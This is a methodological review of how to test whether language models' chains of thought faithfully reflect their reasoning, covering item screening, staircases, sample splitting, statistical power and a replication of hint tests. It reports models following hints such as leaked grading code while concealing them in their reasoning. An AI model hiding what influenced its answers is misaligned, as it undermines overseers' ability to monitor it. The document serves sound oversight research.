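Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the fit can't rank them by difficulty for a later, stronger model. In the two-ability construction, results with reasoning can help. Items that every model fails when it answers immediately may still differ in how many models solve them after reasoning. Because each item has one difficulty for both conditions, the fit applies that difference to immediate answers too. The construction's most doubtful assumption is that this is valid.

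### Difficulty that changes when reasoning is switched on

If an item has the same a and b in both conditions, subtracting one formula from the other gives

ln(p1/(1 − p1)) − ln(p0/(1 − p0)) = a(θ1 − θ0).

The change in log-odds doesn't depend on the item's difficulty b, so in this model reasoning multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item with the same discrimination a. If a = 1.5 and ability is 0 without reasoning and 3 with it, that factor is e^4.5 ≈ 90.

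If a model without reasoning gets a sum of eight numbers right 10% of the time, and does equally well on a question about an obscure person's date of birth, the construction predicts about 91% accuracy with reasoning on both. Writing out the subtotals may well raise accuracy that much on the sum, but reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned. The fit could reduce the error by giving the date question a very low discrimination. That would imply that stronger models are hardly more likely to know the date, which is probably false.

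Paquin and Jain cite earlier work in which chain-of-thought prompting failed to improve accuracy on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, but improved it greatly on its successor, MMLU-Pro. In the planning study, a chain of thought helped with one kind of difficulty but not the other, so the order of the items on a single difficulty scale would change between conditions.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) offers less direct evidence that thinking changes item difficulties. In that study, models simulated human examinees on 15 items. In one setup, difficulties estimated from Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers correlated with those for real examinees at 0.76 with thinking mode on and 0.49 with it off. If thinking had left the item difficulties unchanged, the two correlations should have been about equal. However, with only 15 items, this difference could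 be due to chance.

An item shows *differential item functioning* when two groups of equal ability perform differently on it. Test designers usually check for this by comparing groups of people, but the same check could compare a set of models with and without reasoning. Nobody appears to have run this check for faithfulness tests.

An item can also fail the test when its predicted accuracies are right on average. Huang and colleagues sampled each model once per item and condition, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per model and item. As with Claude's average scores on the nested sentences, a researcher can't tell from such data whether a predicted p0 of 0.1 holds for every item or is an average of items the model always solves and items it never solves. In the second case, the model will give the same answer after deletion on ten of every 100 such items, which a researcher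 could mistake for unfaithfulness.

### Separate difficulties, several dimensions, separate families

The most direct repair is to drop the shared difficulty and fit the two conditions separately. Each item then has a₀ and b₀ without reasoning and a₁ and b₁ with it, and it is in the window if

b₀ > θ0 + 1.386/a₀, and b₁ < θ1 − 1.386/a₁.

The date of birth can now have a high difficulty in both conditions and the sum in only one. For 1,000 items, this raises the number of item parameters from 2,000 to 4,000, with no more answers to estimate them from. Results with reasoning also no longer help estimate how difficult an item is without reasoning when every model fails it that way. This hardly matters for the models already tested, since such items clearly meet the low cut. But the fit can't predict which of them the next model will solve without reasoning.

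Adding dimensions keeps the conditions together and lets items differ in the kind of ability they require, but it also adds parameters. When Huang and colleagues went from one dimension to two, the number of parameters doubled from 1,089 to 2,178, with at most 33 answers per item to estimate them from. The share of held-out answers predicted correctly rose from 84.7% to 86.1%, and reached 86.3% with four dimensions and 4,356 parameters. How the dimensions combined mattered more than their number, since a two-dimensional fit in which strength on one ability could make up for weakness on the other predicted no more answers correctly than the one-dimensional fit.

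*Beyond Scores* (2026) reduces the burden by specifying in advance which abilities each item requires. It predicted whether each of 41 models would solve unseen mathematics items, with an average AUC above 0.81 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 across benchmarks. An AUC of 0.81 means that, given one item a model solved and one it failed, the prediction ranks them correctly about four times in five. This is accurate enough to shortlist items, but not to decide whether a single item has a p0 below 0.2.

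The alternative is to fit each family of problems separately. Hofmann and colleagues tried a multidimensional fit and a single scale for all six of their benchmarks, and both did worse than fitting each benchmark separately. The drawback is that a new model needs its own short test in every family and condition. With five kinds of hint, two conditions and 20 well-matched items each, that is 200 answers before the faithfulness test begins. Each family also needs enough items and enough earlier models for its own calibration.

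Families can share some information without a common scale. In the planning study, an item's difficulty is the average for its task plus an individual deviation, so the estimate for an item with few answers stays close to its task's average. An untried item from the same problem generator would start at that average. An item's wording is a poor substitute for results from models. Paquin and Jain used a text encoder to predict difficulty from MMLU's questions and answer options, and it explained about 13% of the variation, no more than each question's subject did alone.

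## Choosing problems for a new model

Results from earlier models can suggest which problems a new model will need to reason about, but a researcher still has to run the new model to find out. The researcher can screen existing problems, or adjust a program that generates problems until they fall in the target difficulty range.

### Screening with a few runs per item

The simplest procedure is to run the model a few times on each item in a large pool, both with and without reasoning, and keep the items it usually solves with reasoning and usually fails without it. With so few runs, many unsuitable items meet this criterion by chance.

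Dhoot and colleagues, for example, required at least two right answers in four runs with reasoning. A question with a true p1 of only 0.3 passes this rule with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.35.

Screening for a low p0 has the same weakness. An item with p0 = 0.3 has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of failing four runs out of four.

| True accuracy | Right in at least 2 of 4 runs (%) | Wrong in all 4 runs (%) |
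|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 96 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 66 |
| 0.30 | 35 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 69 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 97 | 0.2 |

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions passes the two-of-four rule 26% of the time. Requiring four right answers out of four would let through under 1% of guessed questions, but would also exclude 19% of questions with a p1 of 0.95.

Even this lenient filter roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints. Without the filter, the rate was close to the one Emmons and colleagues reported, so their figure probably includes many questions that the model could not solve. A stricter filter might reduce the rate further, since some questions the model only guessed at must have passed this one.

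The share of selected items that got in by luck depends on the pool. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have a p0 of 0.01 and the other 800 have a p0 of 0.3. Requiring four straight failures keeps about 192 items from each group, so half of the selected items are too easy. Running those 384 items ten more times, and again keeping only the ones the model always fails, leaves about 174 hard items and 5 easy ones. The two rounds take about 7,800 runs, compared with 14,000 if every item were run fourteen times.

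Checking a cutoff of 1% this way takes far more attempts. To show with 95% confidence that p0 is below 0.01, a researcher needs about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Ten failures, the number METR required for its mathematics problems, show only that accuracy is below 26%. Requiring 299 failures also discards most of the items the researcher wants to find. An item with a true p0 of 0.005, half the cutoff, has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row.

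Bürger and colleagues avoided these runs by reading p0 from the model's output probabilities. This works only if the researcher can see the probabilities and the answer is short.

### Turning a dial

A program that generates problems usually has a setting that should make them harder, such as the number of digits in a product or the number of times a rule applies. The researcher can raise it until the model fails without reasoning, but stop before the model also fails with reasoning.

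Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied problem difficulty over a very wide range. Their program generates problems that describe a line of n people in n − 1 shuffled statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", followed by a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The lines ranged from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 questions at each length. The table gives accuracy with reasoning off, except for GPT-5, which ran at its minimal reasoning setting and used no reasoning tokens.

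| People in the line | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 67 |
| 16 | 99.5 | 99 | 94 | 56 |
| 64 | 97 | 98 | 84.5 | 54.5 |
| 256 | 89.5 | 92 | 71 | 54.5 |
| 1,024 | 77.5 | 76 | 59 | 50.5 |

Line length can be used to adjust difficulty, because accuracy falls as the line gets longer. The length at which it falls differs between models. Reasoning restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. GPT-5.4 averaged 77.1% over all lengths without reasoning and 99.4% with medium reasoning effort.

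But these questions would make a poor deletion test at any length. A model that guesses gets half of them right, so average p0 cannot fall much below 0.5. After correction for guessing, GPT-4.1 still solves 55% of the questions about 1,024 people.

Jiang and Zhai point out that the questions also have a shortcut. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement about that person is enough to answer the question. A longer line gives the model more text to search but doesn't force it to take more steps. Asking who stands in, say, 40th place would remove the shortcut and lower the accuracy a model could get by guessing.

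Before using a dial, a researcher should check that it changes difficulty. Dhoot and colleagues' three levels often failed this check. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in one of nine subtests, where the vocabulary questions used increasingly rare words but models found them about equally easy throughout.

A dial's effect can also depend on a setting that the researcher held fixed. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that uses a single forward pass to pick one of the options it is given, without writing any text. They gave it a log in which one user joins and leaves projects up to 16 times, mixed with other users' entries, and asked which projects the user belonged to at the end. With 16 changes, Jev's accuracy was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of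 the log.

With the other users' entries removed, Jev got every question right, including those with 16 changes. With the user's own entries moved to the end of the log, accuracy on questions with 16 changes was 64% when the rest of the log was about other users and 99% when it was essay text of the same length. So the number of changes makes the problem hard for Jev only when the log also contains similar records. An experimenter who increased the number of changes in a log without such records would conclude that Jev has no limit in this range.

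The wording of a problem also affects its difficulty. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. A difficulty setting chosen with one vocabulary may therefore be wrong for another.

Generators can have faults that make items look too easy or too hard. An early version of Jiang and Zhai's program listed the names in the order of the line, which gave the answer away. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% once they shuffled it. In the sample prompt printed in their paper, one of the seven statements appears to be reversed, and the statements as printed don't determine the answer, which would make the item look too hard. If many items had a fault like this, they would pass a screen for low p0 and then lower p1.

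### Searching for both edges

Jiang and Zhai ran the same number of questions at every length, including lengths where the result was predictable. Researchers in human perception call this the *method of constant stimuli*, and often replace it with a *staircase*, which makes the next trial harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. The difficulty then settles around the level that produces a certain success rate.

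*Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025) shows how few trials this takes. Listeners judged which way a sound was circling them. The sound sped up after two right answers in a row and slowed down after one wrong answer. This procedure, called a staircase, settles at the speed where a listener has a 50% chance of getting two in a row right, which means an accuracy of √0.5 ≈ 70.7%. Each staircase stopped after 12 switches between speeding up and slowing down, or after 60 trials.

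To find a window, a researcher needs other success rates. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes *weighted* staircases, which use steps of different sizes up and down. If the difficulty rises by h after a right answer and falls by e after a wrong one, it stops drifting when

p × h = (1 − p) × e.

Take cuts of 0.2 and 0.8, and let the dial be the number of terms in a sum. The researcher runs two staircases:

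- **Lower edge, without reasoning:** add four terms after a right answer and remove one after a wrong answer. This settles where p0 = 0.2, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.
- **Upper edge, with reasoning:** add one term after a right answer and remove four after a wrong answer. This settles where p1 = 0.8.

If the first staircase settles at 12 terms and the second at 60, sums of about 30 terms are good candidates. If the first settles higher than the second, this kind of problem has no window for the model.

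Staircases have several limits. For a cut of 1%, the upward step would have to be 99 times the downward one, so a single lucky answer would throw the search far off. On yes-or-no questions, a staircase aimed at an accuracy of 0.2 never settles, because correct guesses keep raising the difficulty. A staircase can also leave the range of possible settings. In the hearing study, one participant made so many errors at low speeds that the procedure produced a negative speed.

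A more complex approach fits a curve and chooses each trial to improve the fit. The curve in *ALINE* (2025) has a threshold, a slope, a guess rate and a *lapse rate*, which is the chance of a wrong answer no matter how easy the trial is. For language models, the guess rate would cover lucky answers, and the lapse rate would cover failed runs. Including both rates keeps lucky answers and failed runs from looking like changes in difficulty.

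The position of an edge can be unstable whatever search method the researcher uses. Jiang and Zhai asked each question in two equivalent wordings and recorded how often the model gave the same answer to both. They then looked for the shortest line at which this agreement fell below 85%. In simulated repetitions with 200 fresh pairs per length, GPT-5's crossing point was the same only half the time. With up to 3,200 pairs, it still matched only 54 to 64% of the time, because GPT-5's curve lay close to 85% at the crossing. For models with steep curves, the figure was 87 to 100%. It is safer to take items from the middle of the window, where a small error in the edge's position does no harm.

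Both staircases average over many generated items, which can hide items the model always solves, so each chosen item still needs screening.

### Using another model's thinking tokens

Yang and colleagues tested whether a researcher could skip the search and instead look at how long another model has to think. They used 1,131 real decision problems, such as classifying a bank customer's query or applying a policy with dates in it. They ran an open reference model, Qwen3.8-27B, ten times on each problem with thinking on. They defined a problem's *demand* as the median number of thinking tokens in the runs that reached the right answer. They also recorded whether the reference model could answer in a single forward pass.

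Yang and colleagues dropped the 300 items from one source, on which no model did clearly better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. They also dropped 93 items that the reference model got right in at most five of its ten thinking runs. On the remaining 738, Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on items that took the reference model fewer than 250 tokens to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the items that the reference model could answer in one pass, and 74% of the others.

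This is useful as a ranking but weak as a way to pick items with a low p0. The reference model needed reasoning for 92 items, but Jev got 68 of them right in one pass and failed only 24. A researcher who used the 92 as a test set would be wrong to assume that Jev needs reasoning for about three quarters of them, apart from any that it guessed. The other 16 of Jev's 40 errors were on items that the reference model could answer in one pass. Even the most demanding group, at 50%, is far above a cutoff of 0.2.

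Part of the pattern also reflects where the problems came from. On one set of deliberately hard problems, Jev scored 73% and the reference model with thinking scored 99%. On the other four sources, their scores were within about one point of each other. The token count may mostly indicate whether a problem came from that hard set.

The count also depends on the reference model's settings. On Jiang and Zhai's questions, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,014 reasoning tokens at low effort and 2,052 at high effort for the same prompts, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would select different items at each setting. As with Ward and colleagues' o3-mini scale, problems that the reference model cannot solve have no count. Yang and colleagues had a good reason to drop 93 problems, since Jev often gave the same supposedly wrong answer as the reference model, which suggests errors in the answer key. But this kind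 of filter would also remove sound problems that are too hard for the reference model, and those might be the most useful for testing a stronger model.

Thinking tokens are best used to decide which items to screen first. The new model's own runs then have to decide which ones stay.

### An adaptive loop

A screening procedure can save runs by concentrating on promising items. The loop below uses standard statistical methods and invented numbers. For each item, it keeps one *beta distribution* for p0 and another for p1. Each distribution has two parameters, r and w, which act like counts of right and wrong answers already seen. Its expected accuracy is r/(r + w).

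1. **Set the starting counts** from earlier models or from similar items. Here every item starts with r = 1 and w = 3 for p0, and r = 3 and w = 1 for p1. The expected accuracies are 0.25 and 0.75, so the expected reasoning gain is 0.50.
2. **Pick the undecided item with the largest expected gain**, choosing at random between ties.
3. **Run the model** on it four times without reasoning and four times with it, and add the results to the counts.
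4. **Accept** the item if p0 is below 0.2 with at least 90% probability and p1 is above 0.8 with at least 90% probability. **Reject** it if either probability is below 5%, or if it is still undecided after 24 runs in each condition. Otherwise leave it undecided.
5. **Stop** when the loop has accepted 60 items, rejected 100 in a row, or used up its budget. If not, go back to step 2.

Suppose the model fails an item four times without reasoning and solves it four times with reasoning. The expected accuracies become 1/8 and 7/8, and the gain rises to 0.75, so the loop picks the item again. The probability that p0 is below 0.2 is now 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%, which isn't enough. After another four failures without reasoning, it rises to 1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 91%. If the model also solves the item in all four new runs with reasoning, the same holds for p1, and the loop accepts the item after 16 runs. If the model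 instead solves an item in three of the first four runs without reasoning, the probability that p0 is below 0.2 is only 3%, so the loop rejects the item after eight runs.

The loop uses the gain only to choose which item to run next, because an item with a large gain can still have too high a p0. The limit of 24 runs stops borderline items from repeatedly returning to the top of the list. The rule about 100 rejections detects an empty window. If the loop would accept at least 3% of the items, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be less than 5%.

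If the starting counts come from the two-ability version of item response theory and the items discriminate equally, this loop first picks items whose difficulty is halfway between the model's two abilities. These items are in the middle of the window, where ordinary adaptive testing picks few items.

The loop can still accept items outside the window. An item that barely meets both 90% requirements, like the one above, has about a 0.91² ≈ 83% chance of being in the window, assuming the starting counts are sound. Counts taken from older models will tend to understate a stronger model's p0, and the loop will then accept too many items.

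### Fresh runs for the score

The runs used to select an item make it look more suitable than it is. Suppose every item in a pool of 1,000 has a p0 of 0.3. The model will fail about 240 of them in all four screening runs, so their estimated p0 will be zero. New runs on those items would give an estimate of about 0.3. A researcher who reports the screening figures will therefore overstate how much the model needs its reasoning.

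The scores of Yang and colleagues' reference model are inflated because the same runs were used to select items and to measure accuracy. They kept an item only if the model got it right in at least six of ten thinking runs. Removing the 93 items that failed this test raised the model's accuracy from 88.9% to 99.0%. An item that the model solves half the time would pass this filter 38% of the time, and when it passed, its measured accuracy would average 66%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the model's results as an upper reference.

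Selection can also shift a faithfulness score. Dhoot and colleagues subtract a baseline, the rate at which a model picks the hinted option without a hint. They don't specify whether they measured this rate on new runs or on the four runs used for filtering. If they used those four, the baseline would be too low, because the filter favours runs with right answers and the hinted option is always wrong. For a question with a p1 of 0.5 and errors spread evenly over three wrong options, the true baseline is 0.17, but the selected runs would show about 0.12. That difference is about as large as the 0.05 they report for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B on complex hints.

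The problem is more severe for Bürger and colleagues' monitorability score, which divides by the total effect and counts only cases where the measured effect is above 0.08. Among cases with a true effect near 0.08, the ones that pass are those where chance raised the measurement. Calculating the score from the same runs then makes the divisor too large and the score too small. Bürger and colleagues call this a *winner's curse*.

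For example, suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time with an attribute in the prompt and 42% of the time without it, so the true effect is 0.08. Suppose also that the true score is 0.5. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the cases that pass show an average effect of about 0.098 and an average score of about 0.42, which would make the model look less monitorable than it is.

They prevent this by *sample splitting*, drawing two separate batches of 1,000 chains of thought for each case and condition. They use the selection batch to determine whether the case counts, and only the estimation batch to calculate the score. Because the batches are independent, a lucky selection batch doesn't affect the estimate. Two small biases remain, one from dividing by a noisy number and one from capping scores at 1, which lowers estimates when the true score is close to 1.

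Splitting the runs makes the score less precise, because half of them do not contribute to it. Using the second batch to remove more items would bring the bias back. Splitting makes the score accurate for the selected items, but two models' scores on different selections may still not be comparable.

### Two-stage sampling and its cost

Drawing 2,000 chains for everything is expensive. The thyroid task had 500 patients, and each needed one full prompt and 22 more with one attribute deleted. That makes

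500 × 23 × 2,000 = 23 million chains of thought,

or about 1,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, for a model of only 8 billion parameters. Most of this effort would go to attributes that hardly affect the diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues therefore sampled in two stages. They drew all 2,000 chains for the full prompt at the start, because it serves as the comparison for all 22 attributes. For each prompt with an attribute deleted, they first drew only 200. If the effect measured with those 200 chains was below 0.03, they dropped the attribute for that patient. Otherwise they continued sampling to 2,000 chains.

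The cutoff of 0.03 is well below the 0.08 that a case ultimately needs, because 200 runs give a noisy estimate. It still excludes some good cases. The table gives the worst-case risk of excluding one, which occurs when the accuracies are near 50%.

| True total effect | Largest chance of dropping the case |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | about 9% |
| 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.15 | under 0.1% |

The losses are concentrated among borderline cases, so the procedure could miss weak influences but hardly ever a strong one. When accuracies are near 50%, an attribute with no effect has about a 21% chance of passing the first stage. Testing such an attribute then takes about 580 chains on average instead of 2,000, a reduction by a factor of about three and a half. Bürger and colleagues report that the whole procedure usually reduced the sampling required by a factor of two to five.

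The first 200 chains were used in choosing the cases, so they belong in the selection batch. Including them in the estimation batch would reintroduce a mild winner's curse.

Even with these savings, the experiments took about 3,000 hours on A100 chips and 2,000 on the newer B200. Bürger and colleagues give this computing time as the reason they tested no model with more than 31 billion parameters.

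## How many problems and runs a test needs

Screening removes problems, and sample splitting excludes half of the runs from the final score. A researcher therefore has to check whether enough problems and runs remain to detect the effect.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% *significance level*, which is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect a test can detect with that power. If a deletion test with a minimum detectable effect of 30 percentage points finds no significant fall in accuracy, the true fall could still be 15 points.

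Research on language models long neglected statistical power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the minimum detectable effect for several popular benchmarks. On SST-2, the film-review task that Basu and Chakraborty later used, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.02 points for the improvement to be reliably detected. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

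Card and colleagues also describe how to estimate power when no formula fits the design. The researcher assumes an effect size, generates thousands of artificial datasets with that effect, runs the planned significance test on each, and counts how often the test detects the effect.

### Noise from items and noise from runs

A test score varies for two reasons. The problems are a sample of those a researcher could have used, and another sample might be easier or harder. The runs are also a sample, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

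Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If a test has n items and K runs per item, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the model's true accuracy from item to item, and W is the average variance between runs on the same item. For an item with accuracy p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9.

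A faithfulness test usually compares two conditions on the same items, such as an intact chain of thought and one with a corrupted step. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same items also works here. It gives the number of items as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

- δ is the smallest difference in accuracy that the researcher wants to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared sum is about 7.85.
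- ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the true difference between conditions A and B.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs in each condition.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item.

Using the same items in both conditions helps because differences in difficulty that affect both conditions equally cancel out of ω². More runs per item reduce only the two σ² terms and leave ω²/n unchanged.

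Suppose corrupting a step lowers a model's average accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6. If accuracy falls by the same amount on every item, ω² is 0. If it falls from 0.9 to 0 on a third of the items and stays at 0.9 on the rest, ω² is 0.18.

| Runs per item in each condition | Items needed if all fall from 0.9 to 0.6 | Items needed if a third fall from 0.9 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 10 | 3 | 17 |
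| 100 | 1 | 16 |

The formula is an approximation that is inaccurate for very small tests, so the 3 and the 1 are only rough figures. The last column is the realistic one, because a change to the text will usually affect only the items where the model needed its steps. Repeating each item a hundred times shows very accurately which of the 16 items changed, but gives no information about items outside the test.

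Miller works an example in which the true accuracies of two models are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5. He takes ω² to be 1/9 and finds that detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969 items. The conditions he states actually give

1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12,

so 727 items would be enough. His advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since few real tests will match those conditions.

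He also considers a test with 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond. Going from one run per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points. Using the same 1,980 runs per model on 1,980 different items would lower it to about 4.2 points.

Adding runs is enough if the researcher wants to know only about the items in the test. Bürger and colleagues, for example, need many runs to establish that sex affects one particular patient's diagnosis, but they need many patients to claim that it affects diagnoses of that patient's disease in general.

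Reading p0 from the model's output probabilities removes the noise between runs. This doesn't work for answers that follow a chain of thought, because their probability depends on which chain the model happens to write.

Miller advises against removing the noise between runs by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. Suppose a model's accuracies on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A temperature of zero would turn every accuracy above 0.5 into 1 and every accuracy below 0.5 into 0. This would remove the noise between runs but triple the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, and further runs could no longer reduce it.

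### What low accuracy costs

Suppose that corrupting a step makes a model lose a third of its correct answers. If every run uses a different item, the number of runs needed in each arm (with and without the corruption) is

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²,

where a is the accuracy before the change and b the accuracy after it. For a loss of exactly one third, this simplifies to 7.85 × (15/a − 13).

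| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1,075 |

The model loses the same share of its correct answers in every row, but its accuracy falls by 30 points in the first row and 10 points in the fourth. Because the formula divides by the square of this fall, a test at an accuracy of 0.3 needs a sample ten times as large as a test at 0.9.

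Another reason to require a high p1 is that the test then needs fewer runs. If p1 is 95%, the level METR required for its hints, detecting a relative drop of one-third would take about 22 runs per arm. If p1 is 58.8%, the level Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached on hard questions about nested sentences, detecting the same relative drop would take about 98.

If a researcher used 29 runs per arm at an accuracy of 0.3, the power would be only about 14%, so the test would miss the loss about six times out of seven. With so few runs, a difference has to be at least 22 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would be more than double the true loss of 10 points. Card and colleagues warn about this exaggeration. Because of it, an underpowered test can make a chain of thought look more important than it is.

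Guessing further increases the number of runs a test needs. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 47.5%. If it loses a third of what it knows, its accuracy falls only to 40%, because it now guesses on more questions. Detecting this drop takes about 680 runs per arm, compared with 290 if guesses never succeeded and accuracy fell from 30% to 20%.

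### The shrinking count in hint tests

In hint tests, the score can depend on far fewer items than the dataset contains. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) counted a chain of thought towards its faithfulness score only if the model chose another option without the hint and switched to the hinted option with it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated this test in 2026 on thirty models, ten of them Claude models. It used the same six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an answer key in the question's metadata, and leaked grading code. Most models answered 250 or 500 MMLU questions, while Sonnet 4.5 answered 2,994. Every model also answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

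Nearly all of these questions were usable with wrong hints, but very few were usable with correct hints, because a correct hint can change the answer only if the model was wrong without it. On MMLU, the Claude models had between 14 and 63 questions usable with correct hints, apart from Sonnet 4.5, which had 238. On GPQA, they had between 11 and 83.

The table shows what those counts allow, for rates near 50% and with one hint per question.

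| Usable questions | 95% margin for one model (points) | Minimum detectable difference between two models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | ±30 | 60 |
| 14 | ±26 | 53 |
| 63 | ±12 | 25 |
| 83 | ±11 | 22 |
| 238 | ±6 | 13 |

If a model follows the hint on 6 of 11 questions, its measured rate is 55%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. Redwood cautions against drawing strong conclusions from differences between models on correct hints.

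These margins apply to how often a model follows a hint. The margin for the faithfulness score is wider, because that score uses only the questions where the model followed the hint. If a model follows the hint on 7 of 14 questions, only those seven chains of thought can be scored, and the margin is about ±37 points.

Each of the 11 questions appeared with all six types of hint, which gives 66 measurements. They aren't independent, because a model that is nearly sure of its wrong answer may resist every hint. If each question has m measurements that correlate at ρ, the effective number of measurements is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.5, the 66 measurements are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the margin of error narrows from ±30 to ±23 points. With 66 independent measurements, it would be ±12.

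Ignoring groups of related questions can badly overstate precision. In Miller's example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he accounted for the shared passages.

The shortage gets worse as models improve. Sonnet 4.5 missed about 8% of its MMLU questions. A model that missed 2% would need 12,000 questions to produce the same 238 misses. Redwood recommends much harder problems for future tests of this kind. Harder problems would yield more usable questions, but they could also change the result. In Chen and colleagues' study, faithfulness was a relative 44% lower on GPQA than on the easier MMLU for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 32% lower for DeepSeek R1. A researcher who changes datasets to get more usable questions therefore can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

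### Re-asking the questions

Redwood found that all thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 points.

Part of this gap arises because models solve some questions on a second attempt that they missed on the first, as METR had already found. The test counts correct hints only on these missed questions. When Redwood asked them again without a hint, Sonnet 4.5 was right about 15% of the time and Opus 4.1 about 31%. In a hint test, these correct answers look like cases in which the model followed the hint and concealed it.

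Suppose the hint causes the answer to change on 30 of 100 such questions, and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 18 of those 30 cases. The true faithfulness is then 60%. If the model would solve 31% of the other 70 questions by itself, another 22 answers switch to the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. This lowers the measured faithfulness to 18 out of 52, or 35%.

Chen and colleagues' score corrects for chance switches, but the correction assumes that these switches spread evenly over the options. When the hint is correct, chance switches concentrate on the right answer, which is also the hinted one. This problem doesn't arise with wrong hints, because a model that corrects itself switches to an option that wasn't hinted.

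To check how much this mattered, Redwood asked each of these questions without a hint five times in total and dropped every question the model got right at least once. This removed about 41% of the questions. The median gap fell from 34 to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap.

Some self-corrections will remain, because a model that solves a question 10% of the time fails it five times in a row 59% of the time. More attempts would remove more of these questions but leave fewer to score. If the 41% reduction applied to a model with 14 usable questions, about eight would remain. The margin of error would then be ±35 points, even before restricting the sample to questions where the model followed the hint.

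Strict scoring may explain another part of the gap. Redwood's judge model counted a chain as faithful only if it mentioned the hint and depended on it. When a hint is correct, a chain can mention it and still reach the answer by sound reasoning, so dependence is hard to establish. Counting any mention as faithful reduced the median gap to about 21 points. Redwood reports the two checks separately, and the gap could be smaller than either figure if both problems were corrected together.

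For a single model with a dozen questions, a gap of 19 points could easily be chance. Thirty models with gaps in the same direction are much stronger evidence. If the models were independent and each gap were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all thirty agreeing would be about one in 500 million. The models answered overlapping questions and had the same judge, so their results were not independent. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but all thirty results could share a bias.

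### Whether newer models still follow hints

Anthropic had given a different reason for doubting these tests. Its *system cards*, which it publishes with its models to describe their testing, reported that newer models hardly used the hints. According to the passages Redwood quotes, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reported that Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and "in some settings essentially not at all". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the results of such tests "not meaningful", on the grounds that recent models no longer regularly showed the misbehaviour that the tests relied on. The card for Haiku 4.5 called the tests unworkable on recent models.

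Redwood found that every Claude model still followed hints, though less often than the older models in the original study. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate depended on the type of hint. The model almost never adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user, but a black square that marked the answer in worked examples changed its answer on 24% of eligible questions. Leaked grading code had the largest effect. Claude Fable 5, a later model, followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model in the test.

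The statement about Opus 4 covered only some settings, and the user-suggestion result shows that such settings exist. The broader claim about Sonnet 4.5 does not fit Redwood's results. Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, had pointed out the mistake to Redwood, which expected Anthropic to correct the cards.

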